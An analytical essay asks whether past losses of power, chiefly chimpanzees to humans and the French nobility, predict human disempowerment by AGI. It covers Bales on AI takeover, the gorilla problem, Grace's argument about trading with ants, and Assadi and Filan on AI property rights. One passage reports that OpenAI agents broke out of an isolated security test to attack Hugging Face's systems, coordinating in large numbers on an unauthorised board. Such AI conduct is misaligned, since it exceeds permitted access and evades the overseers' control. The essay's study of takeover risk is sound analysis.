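# Chimpanzees, aristocrats and AI: whether past losses of power show what humans would lose to artificial general intelligence

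## What is compared, and how to test the comparison

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work a human can do, at least as well. People who argue about what AGI would do to human wealth and power often look to history, and sometimes to biology, for groups that lost power to something more capable or more productive: chimpanzees to humans, landed aristocrats to industrialists, warrior classes to firearms, conquered peoples to better-armed invaders. Some conclude that ownership and political office will not protect humans either. Their critics reply that many old elites stayed rich, or that AI differs from earlier rivals in the ways that matter.

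A 2025 exchange on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, contains most of the dispute. A member had posted an essay advising people to invest before AGI arrives but not to count on keeping what they bought, mainly because once anyone can fake any record, owners can no longer check what they own or prove that somebody has taken it. A commenter asked how much of its capital the French nobility still had when the Revolution ended, and how much chimpanzees have today, counting territory as their capital, compared with 20,000 years ago. The commenter gave no figures, but implied that the answer to both questions is "very little" and that holdings do not survive the arrival of a stronger party.

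The essay's author partly agreed. If AI capabilities run far ahead of human understanding and control, the author wrote, humans will be the world's second species and will have trouble keeping resources to themselves. But developers are working hard to control AI and make it profitable for its owners, and if they succeed, people with capital will be making AI for people with capital. Revolutionaries took the nobles' property by force, and AI might do the same. The author had a less violent danger in mind, and illustrated it with the same kingdom, where a few nobles make the laws so complex, and the finances so full of loopholes, that they ruin the other nobles through legal means. The author also remarked that the king had to care about the nobles, and the nobles about the peasants, partly because of what those people produced, and AGI could remove that reason.

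The same nobles appear in at least three arguments, each based on a different cause of loss: superior force, legal trickery, and the end of a group's usefulness. The French Revolution is already an awkward comparison for AI, because no new technology drove it and the people who took the property were other French people. Sorting out these arguments requires terms for what a group can lose, and then a way to tell a good comparison from a bad one.

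### What a group can lose

A vested interest is something a group would lose if existing arrangements changed, such as property, office, legal privilege or income. Incumbents are those who hold the property and power when a new technology arrives. With AGI the incumbents are humans, but a minority of humans hold most of the property. In arguments about "our" capital, "our" tends to switch between meaning all humans and meaning only the richer ones.

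An AI takeover is AI systems gaining control over the future at humans' expense, by force or otherwise. Gradual disempowerment is humans losing influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales focuses on cases where AI systems seize power. He sets aside the possibilities that some humans use AI to disempower the rest and that AI makes the world too complex for humans to understand or steer.

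Bales thinks the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it rests on an ambiguity. Power *over* someone is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, and where it is illegitimate, one party's gain is always another's loss. Power *to* do things can grow without such a loss. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may become rich and influential, and the patients gain too. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and resources help with nearly any goal, which is a claim about power *to*. So AI could become far more capable and far richer than humans without humans losing anything, unless something else causes a loss.

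Bales finds two ways AI systems might come to disempower humans. First, they might want control over humans, either to use their labour or to stop them interfering. This applies only in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, because weak systems could not impose such control and very strong ones would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger. Even inside the zone, paying people may be cheaper and safer than forcing them. Second, AI systems might take resources that humans need. This does not require a Goldilocks zone, but it does require what he calls broadly-scoped goals, which stretch over long times and large scales, so that more resources are always useful. Bales grants that the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems have such goals and are radically more capable than humans. However, he regards the arguments for those premises as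 speculative and is himself sceptical of takeover.

He also distinguishes three results. Domination is being under another's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. All three are about power, whereas most of the historical comparisons are about property, so it helps to separate four losses when reading history.

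| What the group loses | What has happened | Nearest term in Bales |
|---|---|---|
| Its share of wealth | It owns a smaller percentage of the total (a relative loss) | None |
| Its absolute wealth | It owns less than before (an absolute loss) | Incapacitation, if too little remains to live on |
| Its control over decisions | Others decide what society does, or what the group's members do | Disenfranchisement; domination |
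| Its lives | Its members die, in the extreme case all of them | None; he sets extinction aside |

One of these losses can easily happen without the others. A family that owns 40 units of wealth in an economy of 100, and 80 units after the economy has grown to 1,000, has doubled its fortune while its share has dropped from 40 per cent to 8. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Nobody has died or become poorer, but humans no longer matter to most of what happens. He leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment. Historical evidence about one loss therefore does not settle questions about another, so a critic who shows that some aristocratic family is still rich has not answered someone worried about who governs.

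### How to test an analogy

An argument from analogy applies the known outcome of a source case to a target case whose outcome is unknown. Kenny Easwaran notes in his review of *By Parallel Reasoning* that such arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones. People typically use them in fields, such as AGI, that they do not yet understand well enough for anything more definitive.

Counting similarities is not a reliable way to judge an analogy, because the similarities may have nothing to do with the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, have the same logical properties: each holds between a thing and itself, works in both directions, and passes along a chain. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but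 nobody would infer that congruent line segments do.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a stricter standard in 1966. She set out an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Similarities run across the table, and causal connections run down each column. She required that the feature carried over be causally linked, in the source, to the features the two cases share, and that nobody has shown that the target lacks the source's essential properties or causes. She also required observable similarities between the cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects this requirement because mathematicians and physicists get good results from purely formal resemblances. It treats her causal condition as sound in spirit but a little too strict, because Benjamin Franklin was able to predict in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning from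 a dozen features lightning shared with laboratory electricity, without knowing the mechanism. Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, loosens the condition, asking that a good analogical argument state a clear relationship that can be generalised.

For historical cases, where causes are most of what anyone wants to know, this comes down to four steps:

1. State the source case and what happened in it.
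2. Name the cause that produced the outcome.
3. Ask whether that cause is present in the target case.
4. Look for disanalogies, meaning differences that would stop the cause from working there.

A neutral example comes from drug research. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds for their effect on spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice bend into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann conjectured that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans showed that meperidine was an effective painkiller.

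In this example, morphine is the source case, pain relief is the outcome, and the cause is whatever morphine does to the nervous system. The bent tail looked like a visible effect of that same action, so it was some evidence that the new drug shared the cause. A shared colour would not have been evidence of this. Differences between the drugs likewise matter only if they affect whether the cause operates. A different taste would not have mattered, but if the human body had destroyed meperidine before it could act, the inference would have failed no matter how many mice had bent their tails.

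Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have living creatures because they resemble the Earth: they orbit the sun and receive its light, they turn on an axis, and several have moons. He did not mention air, water or temperature. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about the properties that might matter. The philosopher Susan Stebbing judged it less harshly, since Reid had claimed only that the idea was "not unreasonable".

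Mill and Stebbing were in effect judging two different claims. An analogy can aim to make its conclusion probable or to show that the conclusion deserves investigation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against confusing the two. The chimpanzee question does reasonably well by the second, lower standard. One species did come to hold most of the planet at the expense of its relatives, so it isn't silly to think it could happen again. The analogy is incomplete as a forecast because the commenter gave an outcome but not its cause.

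### The problem of picked cases

As Aristotle pointed out, even a careful argument from one case leaves out other cases of the same kind. In his example, a war between Thebes and its neighbour Phocis turned out badly for the Thebans. A speaker infers that war against neighbours is an evil, and therefore that Athens should not fight its own neighbour, Thebes. An opponent need only cite a war against neighbours that went well.

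Writers in the AGI debate often choose historical examples for how they ended. Suppose historians could list 200 groups that met a stronger or more productive rival, and that half of them ended up poorer. A pessimist could fill a chapter with ten of the losers and an optimist could fill another with ten of the survivors, and every sentence in both might be true. Adding examples chosen this way does little to strengthen the argument, even though textbooks advise that several analogies pointing the same way make an argument stronger. The historical records are also biased in both directions, because a people that vanished leaves nobody to write its history, and historians rarely describe a family that quietly kept its money as displaced.

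A better method is to choose cases by the proposed cause and only then look at how they ended. A test of whether rulers abandon groups they no longer need should include every kind of outcome for such groups, including those that did fine. Where some members of a class kept their estates and others lost theirs, how they differed is also a better clue to the cause than the fate of the class as a whole.

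Even a complete list of past cases would not yield a probability for AGI, because AGI has features that few if any of those cases share. Humans are designing the possible rival and, for now, own it.

### Where humans and AI stand in law

Humans own all the world's capital today, directly or through companies, governments, funds and other bodies. AI systems are not legal persons under current US law and have no rights or duties of their own, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains. An AI agent can operate a bank account for someone, but the money belongs to the account holder.

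AI systems have no legal rights, and several US states are trying to keep it that way. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026) reported that at least nine state legislatures had introduced or enacted laws against AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. Oklahoma's House had passed its bill in March by 94 votes to 2. By September, AI Frontiers had counted bills in 12 states since 2022 and laws in four: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The laws have little immediate effect, since there were no rights to remove, but they mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood later.

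Scholars disagree about whether giving AI systems legal rights is wise. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the legal system hold them accountable, since an agent with assets has something to forfeit. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting personhood to frontier AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. One fear is that AI systems would use property rights to accumulate wealth and political power at everyone else's expense, although AI Frontiers adds that a sufficiently powerful system might do this without legal status.

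Some governments are considering laws that would allow companies run by AI. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, has a draft law for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" with no directors, managers or employees. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the company could own property and sign contracts in its own name, as its AI directs. The bill must wait until the legislature returns in January 2027, and would at first permit such companies only in a supervised trial that excludes banking. Argentina's government has sent its Senate a bill for "automated companies". elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* describes these as firms that do business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and need no human staff for ordinary operations. The company, not the software, would hold the rights and assets, according to iProfesional's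 *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. The governing bloc in the Senate has since said it wants to require these companies to have humans responsible for them.

Under Delaware's draft, too, each company must have an owner, called a "member", who is roughly a shareholder. The member provides the capital and may be a human or another company. An AI would manage the business autonomously, so the humans who ultimately own it would keep their wealth, and their share of it, but give up day-to-day control.

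## How chimpanzees lost ground to humans

The LessWrong commenter who asked how much capital chimpanzees have left was condensing an argument that writers on AI had made for over a decade, usually about gorillas. Humans are physically weaker than either ape but decide what happens to both, apparently because humans are cleverer. If developers build machines that are cleverer than humans, those machines may come to decide what happens to humans.

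### The gorilla problem

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributed human dominance to the abilities of the human brain, since many animals are stronger than humans. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and he expected the fate of humans to depend similarly on any machine that surpassed them in general intelligence. The one advantage he saw for humans was that they make the first move.

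In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the comparison its name, the "gorilla problem". About ten million years ago, he wrote, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no future except the one humans permit. The problem is whether humans could stay in charge of their own affairs in a world with much more intelligent machines. In the essay *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell defined power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. He expected the harm to come from badly specified objectives that people had given the machines, so his argument does not require machines that develop desires of their own.

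Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses chimpanzees mainly to rebut arguments that superhuman AI is impossible or would not matter. François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, had argued that exceptional intelligence does not bring exceptional power. If it did, he reasoned, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems nobody else could and take over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, yet nobody could have inferred from this that humans would never reach the Moon. He argued that members of one species differ little because they all have nearly the same brain, so their differences reveal little about what a different kind of mind could do.

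Yudkowsky also argued that somebody in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature. He thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans is similar in kind but much larger, and that humans could likewise fail to recognise a superhuman AI's plan even if they saw it.

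Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at book length in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that humans lose control of it. Put together, these writers' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans largely decide the fate of the other great apes.
2. They can do so because they are more intelligent.
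3. Developers will probably build AI systems that are far more intelligent than humans.
4. Those systems would therefore be able to decide the fate of humans.
5. Unless the systems' goals give enough weight to human interests, humans would lose their power, and perhaps their property and their lives.

Russell's gorilla problem arises from the first four, and he poses it as a question that people might answer well. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic about the fifth. The history of apes can show what happened to one species when another became far more powerful, and it offers some evidence about whether intelligence was the reason, but it cannot show whether anyone will build such systems.

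### What happened to the chimpanzees

Chimpanzees live in forest and wooded savannah across tropical Africa, from Senegal to Tanzania. Estimates of the wild population commonly range from about 170,000 to 300,000, though some recent ones are higher. Chimpanzees appear to have died out in Benin, Burkina Faso and Togo.

The best-known measurement of chimpanzees' decline is for the western subspecies, in *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%* (2017). Kühl and colleagues used nests because wild chimpanzees are hard to see but build a fresh nest to sleep in almost every night. Surveyors walk straight lines through the forest and count the nests they pass. If they find ten nests per kilometre in one year and two some years later, the number of nests per kilometre has fallen by 80 per cent, and they can calculate this without knowing how many chimpanzees there were in either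 year.

The researchers collected such counts from 20 sites, each surveyed in two different years, and used a statistical model to estimate the change at each site and overall. They estimated an overall decline of 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014, with a statistically significant fall at 12 of the 20 sites. Over the same period the subspecies' range shrank by about 20 per cent, from roughly 657,600 to 524,100 square kilometres.

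The commenter had proposed counting territory as the chimpanzees' capital. Over 24 years, western chimpanzees lost a fifth of their territory but four fifths of their population. Most of the decline therefore happened on land that still counts as chimpanzee range.

Both figures are estimates. Nests rot faster in some seasons and places than in others, and conservationists did not pick the 20 sites at random, although the sites held most of the known western chimpanzees. The size of the surviving population is even less certain. Kühl and colleagues used a figure of about 35,000. Heinicke and colleagues (2019), in *Advancing conservation planning for western chimpanzees*, put it at about 53,000, with a margin of error from under 18,000 to nearly 97,000. The two teams used different methods, so the higher figure is not evidence that the population recovered.

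Earlier population figures are guesses. Nobody surveyed chimpanzees in 1900, so the one or two million that conservation groups often cite for that year depends on assumptions about how much suitable forest there was and how densely chimpanzees lived in it. Halving the assumed density halves the estimate. No firm figure exists for 20,000 years ago, the commenter's starting point. That date falls near the coldest part of the last ice age, when much of tropical Africa was drier and forest may have covered less ground than in 1900. Chimpanzees have clearly lost a great deal in recent decades, but nobody can say what percentage remains of what they had in prehistory.

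The causes of the chimpanzees' decline are better known. People clear forest for farms, timber and mines. They hunt chimpanzees for meat, kill some that raid crops, and capture infants to sell. Ebola has killed many chimpanzees and gorillas in central Africa, and chimpanzees used to human visitors have caught respiratory viruses from people. The Jane Goodall Institute's *Lost in the Mist* (2016) lists similar causes for eastern gorillas, including habitat loss, wildlife trafficking and hunting around mining sites. The number of Grauer's gorillas, one kind of eastern gorilla, had fallen by 77 per cent since 1994.

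Much of this loss was a side effect of how people used the land, and hardly anyone set out to defeat chimpanzees as rivals. A farmer who clears a hillside wants the land and would clear it whether or not chimpanzees lived there. Hunters kill chimpanzees deliberately, but mostly for meat or money. Logging roads and mining camps bring hunters within reach of animals that were once protected by distance.

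Soares expects something similar from AI. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about humans at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, humans tend to die "as a side effect". The chimpanzee case partly supports him, because it shows that a species can lose most of its members to another that bears it no ill will. In Bales's terms, humans have taken resources from chimpanzees rather than sought control over them, because humans rarely need chimpanzees' labour or fear their interference.

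However, human indifference alone was not enough to cause these losses. As far as anyone can tell, hunter-gatherers shared Africa with chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years without causing losses on the modern scale. The damage grew as humans became more numerous and used more land, and Africa's human population has increased roughly tenfold since 1900. AI systems that occupied a few hundred data centres would not crowd humans out in this way, even if they were indifferent to humans. They would have to expand until their demand for land, energy or materials competed with what humans need to live.

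### What humans later gave back

Humans have also protected apes, which complicates the pessimists' use of the case. Governments have set up national parks and banned hunting in them. Mountain gorillas almost went extinct in the 1980s, as the computer scientist Chirag Shah notes in an essay on Russell's problem, but strong conservation efforts have since raised their number to more than 1,000. Western chimpanzees have had much less protection. Heinicke and colleagues estimated that fewer than one in five lived in national parks or other strictly protected areas.

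Captive apes have gained too. New Zealand gave great apes legal protection from experiments, and British guidelines forbid experiments on chimpanzees, gorillas and orang-utans, according to the magazine Overland. In the United States, invasive research on chimpanzees effectively ended in 2015. That year the Fish and Wildlife Service extended endangered status to captive chimpanzees, and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, said it would retire its remaining research chimpanzees to sanctuaries.

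American courts have refused to go further. In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, asked a New York court to recognise a caged chimpanzee named Tommy as a legal person with a right to liberty. An appeals court rejected the request in 2014, largely because a chimpanzee cannot take on legal duties. The state's highest court declined to hear another appeal in 2018, although one of its judges wrote separately that a chimpanzee is plainly more than a thing.

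These measures saved lives and, in the gorillas' case, let a population grow. But they did not return the cleared forest or give apes any control over what happens next. Humans set the park boundaries and can change them, and chimpanzees have no way to object and little to offer in return.

Protection also came late. Western chimpanzees declined by four fifths while conservation was already a well-known cause with public support and international treaties. Many people cared about chimpanzees, but usually less than about cheap farmland, and many of those who cared most lived far from the forests. An AI system with a mild preference for human survival might preserve some humans in decent conditions, much as people preserve mountain gorillas, but the history of apes gives little reason to think it would also leave humans most of what they now own.

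### Intelligence or culture

So far the case supports the claim that humans decide the fate of the other apes. The further claim that they do so because they are more intelligent is more doubtful.

In his 2020 essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding argues that the analogy rests on a mistaken account of how humans gained power over chimpanzees. He accepts that humans, whose brains are about three times as large, beat chimpanzees at many mental tasks. But chimpanzees have better working memory, and researchers stress more specific differences: humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from one another, and cooperate unusually well within their own groups. These traits led to symbolic language, which lets people store and develop complex ideas, and to technology that improves over generations. Other animals use tools, and some shape them, but only humans build on their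 ancestors' inventions.

Vinding calls each of these a zero-to-one difference. Chimpanzees have no physics, while humans can predict the motion of the planets very accurately. A better physicist, human or artificial, could improve the predictions a little, but humans cannot go from no physics to some again, just as a species can start to accumulate technology only once. AI may do both things better than humans, but in his view its advantage over humans cannot be the same kind as humans' advantage over chimpanzees, because humans already do both and chimpanzees never did either.

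The timing of human success supports him. Anatomically modern humans existed for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and cities and writing are only a few thousand years old. Human brains changed far too little in that time to explain the difference between a band of foragers and an industrial economy, while the stock of knowledge and tools grew enormously. If raw intelligence had been enough, humans should have dominated the planet much sooner.

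*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, raises a similar doubt for a different reason. Its author, who admits to being no expert, objects that the argument rests on a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they do not rule leopards, and leopards quite often kill them. The author knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in a region controls the rest. Humans may therefore owe their position to some qualitative divide between them and other animals, and whether another such divide lies above humans is an open question. A sceptic can look for further cases of aristocrats and warriors losing power, but there are hardly any further cases like that of chimpanzees and humans.

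A commenter under the post adds that the cleverer side doesn't always win, even in a direct conflict. If two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can force a more rational opponent to give way. Committing in advance like this works only if the opponent can neither disable the other car nor avoid the road, and chimpanzees have never been able to put humans in that position.

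Another commenter cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose book *The Secret of Our Success* describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably. The explorers were as intelligent as the locals but did not know how to find and prepare the food. Henrich also describes isolated societies that became too small and lost the ability to make complex things such as boats. In both examples, people with ordinary human brains had less power over their surroundings because they lacked accumulated knowledge.

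Bostrom's account already includes culture, which removes some of the disagreement with Vinding. In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that fairly small changes in the size and organisation of the brain let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations far better than any other species. In this account, the brain made culture possible, and culture then gave humans most of their advantage. Vinding would accept most of this. Both the brain and culture were necessary, since a chimpanzee would not learn physics even if it grew up surrounded by books, and a human who grew up without other people would not invent it.

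The two sides still disagree about what this implies for AI. If culture is the source of human power, then AI systems start on the human side of Vinding's line, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. Russell said in 2022 that language systems already processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any person has ever read. An AI system is therefore more like a newcomer who has read the handbook the explorers lacked, along with most other handbooks, than like a clever animal in the wild.

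Two further advantages come from being software. Training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, as a commenter on the LessWrong post observes, and the expertise dies with the expert. An AI system that has learned something can pass it on by copying, perhaps in seconds or minutes. AI systems can also process information faster than people can. One commenter imagines waking for one day each month while everyone else lives normally, and expects to be overwhelmed by the changes after a few such days. That person would have the same intelligence, language and education as everyone else, but would fall behind because others would have about thirty days for each of theirs.

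According to the post, AI could accumulate knowledge much better than humans do, but this probably matters less than the difference between accumulating knowledge and not accumulating it at all. That may well be right about the size of the leap, but it leaves largely open who ends up in control, since the weaker side can lose everything to an opponent that is merely better at the same things. Many conquered peoples had language, farming and advanced crafts, as did their conquerors.

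Vinding's own example from chess shows that a gap can be modest as a share of the scale and still decide almost every game. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. A beginner has about 300 points and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, while Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate around 3,600. He concludes that human ability covers most of the scale, so the best human is closer to perfection than to a beginner. The 3,600 figure looks shaky now because some lists of chess programs show ratings above it, although those lists are not directly comparable with human ones. Even on Vinding's numbers, however, Carlsen at his peak would be about 700 points below a perfect player and would score less than 2 per cent in a match between them.

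MIRI uses another game, Go, to argue that a machine might not need human culture at all. People built up their knowledge of Go over many centuries. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and surpassed all of that knowledge. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from every one. A machine running a farm or a war would get far fewer trials and much slower feedback. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can exceed accumulated human knowledge, but it is weak evidence about how fast one could do so outside games.

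More recent evidence concerns the abilities Vinding singles out, cooperating and adding to a shared stock of knowledge. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Chimpanzees have never cooperated in numbers close to these, and humans usually need institutions to do so.

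AI's record on producing new knowledge is more mixed. With *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the other results could contain errors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. AI systems can therefore add to human knowledge in at least one field where results are easy to check, but they are less reliable where someone has to judge the quality of the work.

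Vinding also objects that chimpanzees cannot grasp human politics at all, whereas humans know a lot of physics, economics and game theory that would apply to any future AI. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who rejects the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, but humans can think abstractly. Vinding's claim seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, but both can be true. A chess beginner who knows the rules can be certain that a grandmaster's bishop will stay on its own colour, and still have no idea where the next attack will come from.

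Vinding mainly disputes the expectation that a single AI system will suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, as if one brain had made humans powerful. If humans became powerful through culture, power should instead grow through many systems, companies and institutions that learn from one another, and people would have more time to notice. He does not offer this as a reason for complacency. A sudden takeover would be less likely, but gradual disempowerment would still be possible. Chimpanzees also lost ground gradually, over generations of farming, logging and hunting.

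## Why humans do not trade with animals, and whether AI would trade with humans

Humans did not offer the western chimpanzees anything for their forest. People who compare humans with chimpanzees usually assume that AGI would treat humans the same way, because a party that can take what it wants has no reason to bargain. When someone suggests that advanced AI might trade with humans instead of killing them, the usual answer is that humans don't trade with ants.

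### What ants could sell

Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks this answer is wrong about ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants* she lists work that people would gladly trade with ants for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, carrying glue into cracks and looking for smoke inside walls. Humans could not get any of this by force, since killing a colony yields only dirt and a few crumbs. Stealing can replace trade when the weaker side holds an object of fixed value, but not when the value comes from what the weaker side can do.

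Grace estimates a wage for ants that clean floors. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. She rounds this up to $5 because the ants would have to prefer the job to foraging. If meat ants take three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass, they move about 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs she imagines on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour in the United States. These figures are guesses, but sweeping a floor is one of the jobs where ants have the least to offer, because people find it much easier than a job like cleaning the inside of a pipe.

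In her view, humans don't trade with ants because they cannot communicate the offer. Ants cannot learn what people want or that they would get something in return, and they may lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. If the ants in a kitchen could understand only that leaving would get them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other, so the main reason humans don't trade with ants would not apply to them.

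Grace admits that another difference favours the ants, because they can do things humans can't, whereas AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually. Humans would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to humans. She thinks this could happen well after AI becomes powerful, and that humans could keep various niche uses until then. Even a creature with no useful skills can be worth paying to move out of the way.

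That last service would not earn much, because no buyer needs to pay more for it than eviction would cost. Suppose a farmer could drive chimpanzees off a hillside with $50 of labour. If the chimpanzees could talk, they could charge the farmer at most $50 to leave, however much the hillside was worth to either side. A stronger buyer could evict them for less, so they would have to charge less.

Chimpanzees are a harder case for Grace's argument than ants. In laboratories they learn to exchange tokens for food, so they understand at least the basics of a deal, and dogs can learn dozens of words. Yet humans rarely trade with either. Humans own dogs, which they bred from wolves over thousands of years to want to please. Chimpanzees can do little work that would justify the expense and danger of keeping them, since they are strong enough to maim their handlers. Failure to communicate explains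 fairly well why humans don't trade with ants, but another reason they rarely trade with chimpanzees is that chimpanzees have little to sell. Humans may one day have little to sell to AI as well, though Grace suggests that they might not become useless so easily.

### The ice-cream seller and the pigs

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi uses Grace's argument to support his broader view that AI systems that owned property would respect human property too, since each would fear being the next to lose what it had. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He defended the essay in February 2026 on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, in *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*.

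Filan objected that comparisons between groups of humans may be the wrong ones, because AI systems might relate to humans as humans relate to tigers, which people cage and whose land they take. Assadi replied with Grace's example of ants and added that people would gladly give mosquitoes artificial blood in exchange for not biting, if mosquitoes could understand the offer.

But Filan said AI systems might think of humans the way humans think of ants. Ants do not understand English or the idea of a trade, and nobody can teach them. AI systems may have economic arrangements as far beyond the joint-stock company as trade is beyond ants, and may find it too much work to explain anything useful to a human.

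Assadi answered that the human economy already contains gaps of this kind. A man selling ice cream on a beach does not understand Amazon's corporate structure or internal software, and might not even after ten years of lessons, yet Amazon does not rob him. Filan summed this up by saying that people take part at whatever level of commerce they can understand and miss out on the fancier levels. Assadi agreed, provided that both parties started out in the same system of property rights.

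This is a good answer to the objection about understanding. The ice-cream seller can buy supplies, rent a pitch and sell to Amazon's employees without knowing how Amazon works, and humans could likewise deal with AI systems whose methods they could not understand. The example explains less well why the seller is safe. If Amazon's managers took his cart, he could call the police, whom Amazon does not command. Humans would be in his position only if some authority could still restrain the AI systems. Assadi's argument about AI systems fearing for their own property is meant to fill this gap.

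Filan offered pigs as a possible counterexample to that argument. Animals may not understand property, but in some sense they understand not wanting to die, and humans kill them anyway. Assadi replied that animals do not take part in any norm against killing. Wild hogs and cattle sometimes kill people, and chickens refrain only because they are so weak.

Filan thought this was the wrong kind of reciprocity. In Assadi's account, each AI system's fear of stronger systems that may come later protects humans. To match that, humans would have to spare pigs for fear that AI will one day treat humans as humans treat pigs. Filan observed that humans have not done this.

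Assadi said that most people have never imagined having a successor, whereas AI systems will know from the start that better ones are coming. He wondered whether he should go back to being vegetarian. Filan's impression was that people who work on AI risk are vegetarian more often than the general public, but that most of them still eat meat, even though they have thought about successors more than almost anyone. Assadi could fairly reply that eating pork has no obvious effect on what AI systems do later, while an AI system that robbed humans would directly set an example for other AI systems. Even so, Filan had the better argument, because expecting to meet a stronger party one day does not by itself make people treat weaker ones well.

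Assadi also pointed out that people kill pigs because pigs in particular are good to eat. AI systems would have no similar reason to want human bodies, since most of the matter humans control is outside their bodies. Filan accepted this but noted that humans need some of that other matter to live. Assadi's argument is therefore a better reason to expect AI systems to leave human bodies alone than to expect them to leave human property alone, since an AI system with no use for people might still want their farmland and power stations.

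Filan and Assadi ended by discussing how much better AI systems could become at coordinating. Filan thought it would be a crazy coincidence if humans, the first species to build a technological civilisation, had already found every big step in coordination. Language and trade set humans far apart from other animals, and he thought another advance might set AI systems far apart from humans. His clearest candidate was the ability to simulate other parties accurately. Assadi agreed that this would be useful. Before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate the person in a thousand scenarios to check for fraud.

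Assadi gave four answers. Another step might never come. If it did, it might matter as little as the gap between Amazon and the ice-cream seller. Some AI systems would also fail to make the step, and would worry that they were next if the others robbed humans. Finally, humans might improve themselves enough to keep up.

The third answer is stronger if many steps lie ahead, because then nearly every AI system has reason to fear that a later one will leave it behind. It doesn't work for systems that have made the last step, so, as Filan noted, Assadi then has to rely on the less capable systems going on strike if the most capable ones start taking property. Filan also expected AI systems to be easier to upgrade than humans, because developers can design them for it. Assadi replied that upgrading humans would not have to be as efficient as upgrading AI systems, so long as it wasn't hopelessly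 inefficient.

Neither of them could settle the matter, because nobody knows what the next step would be. But the case for expecting trade to fail doesn't depend on there being a next step, since an AI system could understand every human offer and still turn it down because humans had nothing worth buying.

### Comparative advantage and its limit

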